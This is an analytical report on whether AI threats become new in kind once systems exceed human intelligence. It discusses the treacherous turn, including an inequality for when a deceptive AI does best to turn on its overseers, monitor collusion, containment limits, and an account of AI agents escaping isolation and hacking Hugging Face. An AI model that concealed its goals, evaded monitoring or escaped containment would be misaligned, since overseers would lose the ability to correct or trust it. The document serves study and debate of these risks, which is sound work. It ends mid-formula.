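# Whether AI Threats Change in Kind Once Systems Exceed Human-Level Intelligence

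## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) threatens digital security in two ways. People use AI systems to attack other people's computers, accounts and money, and an AI system can also do damage that no person intended. Researchers disagree about how the danger grows as the systems get better. It may grow steadily, with each new model making familiar crimes a little cheaper to commit, or it may change abruptly at some point, after which defences built for the old threats no longer help.

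A common view is that AI threats change in kind at human-level intelligence. This view makes two claims. The first is that below human level, AI only amplifies digital threats that people already pose. Fraud, break-ins and propaganda get cheaper, faster and more frequent, and more people can attempt them, but a security officer from twenty years ago would recognise every one. The second is that new threats appear above human level, because nobody has ever had to defend a computer network (or anything else) against an opponent more capable than the best people. One claim can be true without the other. New threats might come from systems still worse than people at most things, which would make the first claim false but not the second. It is also possible that even very capable systems only amplify existing threats, in which case the second claim is false.

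### Three ways AI changes a threat

Testing the view requires distinguishing a new threat from more of an old one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change the typical character of attacks, a division that later writers still use.

Their example of expansion is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, which limits how many victims an attacker can pursue. Software that does this work removes the limit, so more attackers can use the method, use it more often, and target people who weren't previously worth the effort or whose language they don't speak.

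The 2018 report gives speech synthesis as an example of a new threat. Most people cannot imitate another person's voice convincingly, so a system that can makes a new kind of impersonation possible. The change in the character of threats is subtler. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon rather than a handgun need not be at the scene, and if many attackers work at such a distance, the typical attack becomes harder to trace.

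Human-level intelligence plays no part in this scheme. Voice imitation requires a system that beats most people at one task. Another new threat depends on AI being worse than people. A self-driving car may misread a stop sign if a few pixels in its image are changed, though any human driver would still see a stop sign. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to play a central part in many security problems well before it could outperform people at everything. So there was already some reason in 2018 to doubt the first half of the two-part view, at least in their sense of "new".

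They meant something fairly loose, though. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to talk a clerk into a bank transfer is committing an old fraud by a new method. They also considered only people who attack with AI or exploit its weaknesses, using technology plausible within five years. Their division therefore leaves out systems that do harm without an attacker. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites them for the point that AI can change misuse in kind as well as in degree. Whether it has done so depends on what counts as a change in kind.

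### Four tests of a change in kind

From here on, a threat counts as new if it passes at least one of these tests. Otherwise, it is an amplified threat, however large.

1. The precedent test: the harm has no precedent.
2. The actor test: the system itself, not a person using it, is the threat actor (the security field's term for whoever carries out an attack).
3. The defence test: a defence that used to work stops working because people can no longer check or match the system.
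4. The recovery test: a failure leaves no chance to recover and learn.

The precedent test is based only on the harm caused. Read strictly, it does not count the altered stop sign as a change in kind, because a stolen stop sign causes the same crash. A looser reading that also counted new methods would make nearly every technical advance a change in kind, so the test would no longer help distinguish between threats.

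The actor test follows a distinction that most surveys of AI risk now make. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate misuse, where a person intends the harm and the system may work exactly as designed, from misalignment, where the system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. This difference affects security work. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the usual phrase "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. He also notes that the source of a risk can fall anywhere on a wide spectrum from human to AI, depending on how much autonomy the system has. Some cases will therefore pass the actor test only partly.

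Only the defence test refers to ability relative to people. It depends on the capability gap, which is how far a system's ability exceeds that of the people or other systems that must check it. If human level is an important line, this test should show why. But a narrow system can open such a gap too. People have long confirmed a caller's identity by recognising the voice, and Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from a real recording. Recognition by ear would then fail, even though the program may be unable to do anything except produce speech. They added that specially designed authentication could restore the check. Losing a defence is much less serious when people can replace it.

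The recovery test classifies risks by severity. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects something like a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its potential. Societies usually learn safety from accidents, but nobody could do so after an existential failure. Threats from other technologies could also be existential by this test, and a very capable AI system could do a great deal of damage from which humanity could still recover.

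A single case can pass one test and fail another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many actions without a person approving each one) when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites the episode as a sign that such systems already operate autonomously and in ways that look designed to evade detection. The case passes the actor test because no person picked Hugging Face as a target. It fails the precedent test because criminals often break into companies. It also fails the recovery test. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found within about a week that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The defence test is harder to score. The agents escaped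 their isolation, but investigators could still reconstruct what had happened, and to that extent the fault looks more like weak containment than a gap nobody could close.

### What "human-level" could mean

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", as CBS News quotes him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a similar standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Both definitions require a wide margin, but only Bostrom's allows for a few exceptions. This report follows Bostrom and uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive domains. A system that beats the best people at a single kind of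 task is superhuman in that domain but may be useless in others, as a chess program is.

Neither definition specifies what counts as human level, and proposed standards differ widely. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth.) *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes systems at the level of the average person, systems that match experts on most tasks, and systems that independently do nearly all intellectual work at expert level or better.

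An organisation is far harder to outperform than any individual. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place AGI at the level of the median person but reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Otherwise the standard would rise with every tool people invent, and the experts could in principle meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it.

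The right human benchmark for an AI threat depends on who is defending. A fraudulent phone call has to fool one ordinary person. Malicious code may have to get past an expert reviewer, and an attack on a national payment system has to beat an organisation with staff, procedures and backups. A system could be well above the level of the ordinary person but well below that of the organisation.

*Levels of AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is the most widely used attempt to put numbers on these terms. It rates performance and generality separately.

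| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people paid to do small tasks online) |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
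| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to receive a general rating at that level. Morris and colleagues do not specify how many tasks count as "most" or which ones.

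They also come closer than most to stating the two-part view in exact terms. Below Expert AGI, they write, risks probably stem more from what people do with the systems. Many of the extreme concerns, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional level and above. They hedge this view and put the line in an unexpected place, since Competent AGI, which they think is probably the best fit for many existing definitions of AGI, falls on the safer side. They think risk also depends on how much autonomy people give a system and on the order in which it gains skills. For example, a system might master chemical engineering before it learns to reason about ethics.

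### No single level for current systems

Today's models are hard to place on such a ladder because their abilities are uneven, which the field calls jaggedness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this variation makes it hard to assess general-purpose AI with a single metric. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an extreme case. It scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics collection from the research institute Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Very few people could attempt those problems. But the same model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can solve, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

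That second figure needs some unpacking. The games come without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score measures economy of action. For each level the scorers take the number of actions a human player needed, divide it by the number the AI needed, and square the result:

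level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels carry more weight. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, not 10%. By the same formula, an AI that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human would score 63%, so Astra's 62.7% does not mean that it failed a third of the games. "People solve every environment" means that at least one human tester solved each environment, not that every tester solved them all.

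The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In July, OpenAI had found a similar harness effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly at the games even though it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that poor performance to the test setup.

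The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because every model gets the same treatment. But the higher score seems the better guide to a threat, since an attacker will use whatever setup works best. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the setup around it, much as a person would count as more intelligent with a calculator than without one.

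How AI compares with human experts also depends on how much time both are given. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The models in that comparison are old by now, and AI can improve quickly in areas where it is weak. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. AI has improved less at physical work. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, which the same paper cites.

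Later reports remain mixed. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two results. In November, Common Dreams reported that a mathematician at Anthropic believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified the proof. Days later, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute had told CBS News in September that current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Wang and Mitchell are partly talking about different things, because a system can excel at mathematics and still lack much of what Mitchell means by general.

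*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) drops AGI as a milestone because AI systems gain different abilities at different times, and a system can threaten national security before it can do everyday tasks such as folding clothes. The paper proposes watching instead for three abilities that could do grave harm: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. Developers' own "High" and "Critical" risk levels likewise refer to particular abilities.

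## Theoretical arguments that superhuman systems bring new threats

The claim that new threats begin above human level comes mostly from theory. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states it most plainly, predicting "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting a system to pursue the ends its developers intend), draws the line in roughly the same place. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he rates the extinction risk from present chatbots as low but worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

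Nobody has built a system that exceeds human-level intelligence, so the case that one would bring new threats has to rest on argument. Some of the arguments are much better than others, and one of the best known has little to do with intelligence.

### A failure with no second chance

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) collected AI failures from 1959 to 2016, leaving out any that hackers had caused on purpose. Their list includes the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, a robot that killed a man in 2015 and a chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter in 2016. They generalized from these failures that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X.

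Yampolskiy and Spellchecker start from the premise that every security system eventually fails. They consider most failures tolerable. When ordinary computer security breaks down, someone loses money or privacy, occasionally a life, and the defenders do better next time. They put failures of narrow AI at the same level. But they argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system could destroy everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. They conclude that AI safety has a different goal from cybersecurity. Security staff try to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the keepers of a superintelligence would have to prevent all of them, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think nobody can do.

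This argument is based on the recovery test, and it also includes a point about the defence test, for which human level is a meaningful threshold. A person can play the part of a human-level AI in a safety exercise and try to break out, but nobody can convincingly play an AI above that level.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the paper asserts more than it argues for. The paper also switches between AGI and superintelligence, sometimes from one sentence to the next. The distinction matters because the paper elsewhere compares making an AGI safe to making a particular human being safe. People lie, steal and kill, and thousands of years of law, education and religion have not stopped them, yet societies survive. By that comparison, a single system at human level would be about as dangerous as a person. The argument for a final failure therefore has to be about systems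 well above human level, or about very many systems at once.

One can also dispute the idea that control is all or nothing. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), a post by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes two ways alignment might fail. The system might scheme for power, or it might do something like reward hacking, where it earns its training reward by a shortcut. The second kind of failure need not threaten anyone's existence, so how final a failure is depends on its kind.

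One entry in the 2016 list complicates the picture further. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The software was primitive, but the error was dangerous because the Soviet Union could have responded with nuclear weapons, starting a war from which recovery might have been impossible.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known explanation of why a dangerous system would pass its developers' tests, which he calls the "treacherous turn". The argument assumes that the system has a goal, but only in the sense that a chess program has one, meaning that it reliably picks moves that lead to a win.

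1. A system has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want.
2. While the system is weak, they can retrain it or switch it off.
3. The system can work out that they would do so if they saw the conflict. Cooperating therefore serves its goal, whatever the goal is.
4. The developers observe good behaviour and give the system more freedom and resources. If smarter versions behave better than earlier ones, the record seems to show that intelligence brings safety.
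5. Eventually the system becomes strong enough to get its way against opposition. Cooperation stops serving its goal, and it acts without warning.

The last step requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Without that lead, the system's turn against humans is a crime or revolt that people can stop.

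A little arithmetic shows why the system must also be able to predict its overseers. Suppose it does best by turning on them only when

p × W > C

where p is its chance of success, W is what success is worth by the measure of its goal, and C is what it can expect from continued cooperation. (A failed attempt counts as zero.) If W is 100 and C is 60, the system does best to wait until its chance of success passes 60%. But p depends on what the overseers inspect, what they would notice and how fast they would react. A system that judges these things badly will move too early, or will misbehave during a test that it mistook for real use. Either mistake exposes it.

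The same inequality shows how a warning might come. If the system expects its developers to replace it soon, C is small, and with C at 5, a 6% chance is worth taking. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* concedes that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because more powerful systems are on the way. It adds that a system with a chance of 95% or more would still be in a significantly new situation that the earlier attempt had not tested.

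The treacherous turn passes the actor test, since the system itself is the attacker. It also passes the defence test if the concealment works, because examiners then learn nothing from the system's good behaviour. But concealment alone has plenty of precedent, since spies and embezzlers have always behaved well until they saw an advantage in doing otherwise. It also requires a fairly narrow ability, which is to out-predict one particular group of overseers.

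Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replies that systems may behave deceptively before they can deceive competently (another commenter quotes him under Yudkowsky's post). There should then be many systems that try to deceive but do it badly, and developers can study those. How much this helps depends on how developers respond. Penalising every lie they catch may produce either an honest system or one that tells only the lies they can't catch.

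Bostrom also described a version of the treacherous turn that involves no lying. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will at first do helpful things, because that is the only way it can achieve the goal. Once it is able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it does that instead, because it is more effective. Marks's reply does not apply to this case, because there was never a hidden plan to discover.

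A different objection is that no single system may ever gain a decisive advantage. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that billions of capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence does, and that cheap, fast models could read the memories and messages of a suspect AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer that such agents might collude and leave people out. Kraus doubts this because imperfectly aligned monitors might still prevent widespread collusion. Neither side has much evidence, because the answer depends on how systems that do not yet exist would treat one another.

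### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) centers on a related difficulty, which would remain even if no system ever lied in a test. The book's online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* explains it most clearly.

1. At first AI systems are too weak to overpower people, so developers survive any test that goes wrong.
2. Later, one system or a group of them could kill everyone if they preferred to.
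3. Having that option changes the situation in which the systems act, and no laboratory can reproduce it faithfully.
4. Every safety method therefore enters the later period untested in the conditions that count.
5. If a method fails there, nobody is left to correct it.

So the methods have to work the first time. The supplement compares the problem to choosing a dictator. If you wanted to know whether your colleague Bob would abuse absolute power over your country, you could make him the mock dictator of his town. You would learn little, because the townspeople would be watching him and could still overrule him, and he couldn't order an army to intimidate parliament.

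Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a real chance to take over, then see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fail too, because an AI that falls for a fake weapon differs from one that can build a real weapon and understand it in detail. Training on the first kind of AI still happens in the "before" period.

Yudkowsky's 2026 post supports the argument with two space probe failures. In November 1982, engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates NASA had planned to use to correct errors. The Mars Observer, lost in 1993 three days before it was due to enter orbit, illustrates the limits of prior testing. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve for eleven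 months in weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. The physics and chemistry were well understood, but no test on Earth had matched the conditions of the flight.

The argument rests on the recovery test, supported by the defence test. Its critics mostly accept that a first dangerous attempt will come, but they dispute how much people can learn beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments before it. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from them. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, adds that people can learn from failures short of extinction, for example by catching an AI in an attempt to seize power. He also notes that people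 sometimes get complicated things right on the first try, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough.

The critics are partly arguing against a position that Yudkowsky does not hold, at least in writing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal, but also that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information beforehand. His defenders say the issue is whether people learn enough from it. One of them compares the critics to someone who is asked whether this month's sales will cover the rent and answers that sales bring in money. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of what works on one generation of systems carries over to the next. Another commenter notes that the 2026 post gives no way to estimate this, and the replies don't either.

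A further objection is that a takeover would be the AI's first attempt too, so if untested plans usually fail, the AI's plan should usually fail as well. But people would have to stop every attempt, because a single successful takeover would be enough.

### Gradual and sudden progress

How much carries over should depend on how far the last safe test is from the first dangerous system, and therefore on how abruptly AI improves, which the field calls takeoff speed. According to a summary by the research project AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

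Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI progress would be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so he expected someone to build a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI first. That version would already transform economies and armed forces. The first system able to overpower people would then appear in a world that already had many systems nearly as capable, and people would have years of experience with their faults.

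Christiano proposed a test to settle the disagreement. Progress counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At roughly 3%, the pace of recent decades, doubling takes more than twenty years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any past growth in the world economy, and it could easily fall into Bostrom's moderate class.

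A gradual takeoff is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The post reports researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 post restates the dispute in terms of control theory, arguing that people stay in control as long as they correct a system faster than it drifts off course. On this view, faster AI progress is dangerous only if methods of checking and correction fail to keep up.

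Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not make clear why they expect a sharp jump in ability between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to make the outcome irreversible. He suspects they have in mind something like the step from chimpanzees to people, where brains several times larger led to an enormous difference in ability. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover good alignment methods by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. But this may be too strong, because a system could make useful contributions without being able to do the whole job alone.

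A commenter on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* makes the gradualist case using the book's rocket analogy. Even if releasing a powerful AI is like launching a rocket that has to fly correctly the first time, the commenter argues, the rocket might have only twice the thrust of anything engineers have tested. That is a hard problem, but engineers solve problems of that size.

Even if progress is gradual, there is still a threshold. A system's chance p of winning a conflict with humanity can rise smoothly from 10% to 95% and still cross the point where p × W exceeds C on a particular day. That crossing is enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a first critical try will happen. Their much stronger claim, that the try will almost certainly fail, also requires conditions before and after the crossing to differ widely. They support this mainly with analogies to probes, reactors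 and computer security. Kraus answers with another analogy, that nuclear weapons descend from explosives while AI so far descends from comparatively harmless chat assistants. He wrote that in December 2025, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since weakened his analogy.

### Plans nobody can list

An amateur chess player can predict that he will lose to a grandmaster but not which moves will beat him, because foreseeing them would take a grandmaster's skill. More generally, the argument is that a much more capable opponent will find strategies its victims cannot think of. Because people design defences against strategies they have thought of, their defences will have holes they cannot locate in advance. Kraus quotes the book's comparison of humanity facing a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

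The argument rests on the defence test, and it depends on the size of the capability gap more directly than any of the other arguments. It also explains why people who expect a catastrophe often decline to describe it. *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents its takeover story as only an example. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger in September 2026, has admitted that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

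The AI researcher Toby Walsh finds this exasperating. In a commentary for CNA, *How would AI kill all humans?*, he calls it a catch-22 because only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do, so the rest of us are like a dog asked to imagine nuclear war. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told The Guardian that claims about the probability of such scenarios are unscientific because they can be neither confirmed nor refuted, according to MK.ru's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026). The Greek site Newsbeast also reports her complaint that too few people give concrete examples of what a superintelligent AI would do. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of the AI company Mechanize review the book and find no clearly stated premises in it and no theory that data could refute. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil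 examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found the debate fragmented and full of bold, often unsubstantiated claims.

Khlaaf's objection is strong against precise percentages but needs some qualification against the scenarios themselves. The claim "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is refutable in principle, since it would be false if someone built it and people survived. But nobody can use that test to decide whether to build. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives the same problem as a reason for alarm, since the answers may come only when it is too late to use them. Because the danger can't be tested in advance, the argument cannot show that it is large, though this is no evidence that it is small.

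The argument from unlistable plans does not provide a threat model, which in security work identifies an attacker, what the attacker can reach and what the attacker might do there. It implies that any list of threats will be incomplete, which is an important kind of uncertainty but gives outsiders no specific mechanism or date to examine. A claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on 12 September 2026 comes much closer to a threat model. He said that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI bots could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei may be wrong, but outsiders can dispute the mechanism and check the prediction against its deadline. MK.ru reports two replies. The critic Gary Marcus said that much of the internet runs on infrastructure belonging to Cloudflare, Google and Amazon, which he doubts anyone could disable for long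 without a government's involvement. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said that the internet is too varied for one botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to persist in all its parts, and that traffic tends to route around damage.

The chess comparison also assumes complete information, since a chess player sees the whole board and knows all the rules. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs nothing more philosophical than the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that this progress will at some point pass human intelligence. This answers Pinker's first point but not his second, because a brilliant plan for a new weapon may depend on facts that nobody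 has measured yet. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around this shortage by running simulations, extracting far more from existing data, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus thinks these methods could speed up research a great deal but still leave some inventions out of reach, particularly for a system only moderately better than people.

### The halting problem

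Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer what looks like a mathematical proof that the defence test is bound to be met. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable.

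Containing an AI, on the paper's definition, means letting it act when its actions are harmless and stopping it when they are not. That requires a checker, Harm(R, D), which says whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker. Now take any program T with any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

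1. run T on I;
2. when T finishes, harm people.

HaltHarm runs T in isolation, where T can do no harm, and harms people once T halts. If T runs forever, HaltHarm harms no one. A perfect checker would therefore label HaltHarm harmful if T halts and harmless if T does not. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

The proof is sound, but it does not involve intelligence. It uses HaltHarm, a simple two-line program. Superintelligence enters only afterwards, through the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program. An ordinary laptop can do that too, within the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues concede this, writing that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They suggest that this practical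 confidence may not extend to superintelligence, which may be true but does not follow from the theorem.

Undecidability also leaves room for proofs about particular programs, because it rules out only a single method that works for every program. The paper's own example is the busy beaver, a small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No method can decide for every program whether it is a busy beaver. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved, and nobody knew whether any of them would beat the record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record stands.

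Engineers already use formal proof in this way for safety-critical software such as train scheduling, by restricting what the programs may do. They can also refuse to run any program whose safety they cannot prove, so the checker no longer has to judge every program correctly. This blocks many harmless programs, but no theorem shows it to be impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty, which require it to take in the state of the whole world. They may well be right, but their objection concerns how much usefulness is lost in making a program safe, and it would apply just as much to any less capable program given the same task.

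The paper's assumption that the machine's language contains at least one operation that harms humans is more revealing than its theorem. Without such an operation, checking the machine for harm is trivial, whatever the machine can compute.

### Three conditions behind the other arguments

The arguments about final failure, treacherous turns, untested methods and unlistable plans also depend on the system having access to some means of doing harm. Writers often leave this condition unstated because they assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain whatever access it lacked. Walsh thinks this confuses intelligence with power. Turning the planet into paperclip factories, as in Bostrom's example, would need planning permission, Walsh argues, and courts and protesters would get in the way. This is a fair objection for a system that needs permission to act, but a weaker one for a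 system that can break into computers or pay people to act for it.

People can at least examine what an AI has access to without predicting anyone's plan. According to Gulf News, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because strict safeguards protect their command systems. They added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision chain, or if an AI gained unauthorised access. The conclusion holds only while the safeguards do, and a capable enough system might find a way past them that RAND did not consider. Governments can still use the conclusion to identify which connections to avoid.

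The arguments also depend on a goal that conflicts with what people want, because a system can be far more capable than its overseers and still do exactly what they ask. Kraus thinks the book relies too heavily on evolution to show that a conflict is likely. Evolution favoured reproduction and produced creatures that like ice cream, but no engineer could pause the process, run tests and change course. The conflict could also come from a person, if a superintelligence faithfully served someone ruthless whose goals opposed everyone else's. This threat would fail the actor test, because the attacker would be a person, but it could still pass the defence and recovery tests.

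Finally, each argument requires a different large capability gap. The treacherous turn requires an advantage in predicting overseers. Unlistable plans require an advantage in strategy across many fields, and a decisive advantage requires one over whole organisations and their machines. A system slightly better than the best person at most things might have none of these advantages if its overseers have good tools, while a system much worse than people at most things could still have an advantage in predicting overseers.

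## Theoretical arguments that human level is the wrong dividing line

Every argument for drawing the line at human level depends on a capable system being able to obtain some means of doing harm. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that those means deserve more attention than the system's intelligence. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, divides any threat into a central system, which makes the decisions, and peripheral systems, through which it acts on the world. Peripheral systems include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and even words, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution.

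A central system, such as a brain, cannot hurt anyone without peripheral systems to act through, however clever it is, while an asteroid can do enormous damage with no intelligence at all. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he directed the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in two years of peace. He could not have done this with the same brain in Switzerland.

Sotos uses the word "savant" for software that is superhuman in one or a few domains, from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts how proteins fold. He claims that for any given peripheral system, a person with savant software can pose much the same threat as a superintelligence, and sooner. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a machine that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people could design a plague with specialised software and make it in their own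 laboratory long before then. He adds that extraordinary biology software has to exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence must by definition excel at biology too. This shows only that the biology software cannot come later than the superintelligence. A general system might acquire the skill at the same time as its other abilities, leaving no long period in which only the narrow software exists.

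### One more attacker

Sotos backs the claim with a formula. Suppose that N people or machines could each end civilization, that they act independently, and that each has the same chance P of doing it in any one year. Civilization then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime, which he calls LD50, for "lethal duration":

LD50 = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

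If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time is 231 years. If a superintelligence is added and has the same chance, the median falls by 28 days, or by less than seven hours when there are 30,000 biologists. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more to human survival than one extra molecular biologist.

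That conclusion follows only if the newcomer is about as dangerous as a biologist, and he knows that many readers will reject this. He therefore also considers a superintelligence with a 0.05 chance of ending civilization each year, 50,000 times the biologists' figure. When the chances differ, the logarithms add up. With S for the newcomer's yearly chance, the formula becomes:

LD50 = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P) + ln(1 − S))

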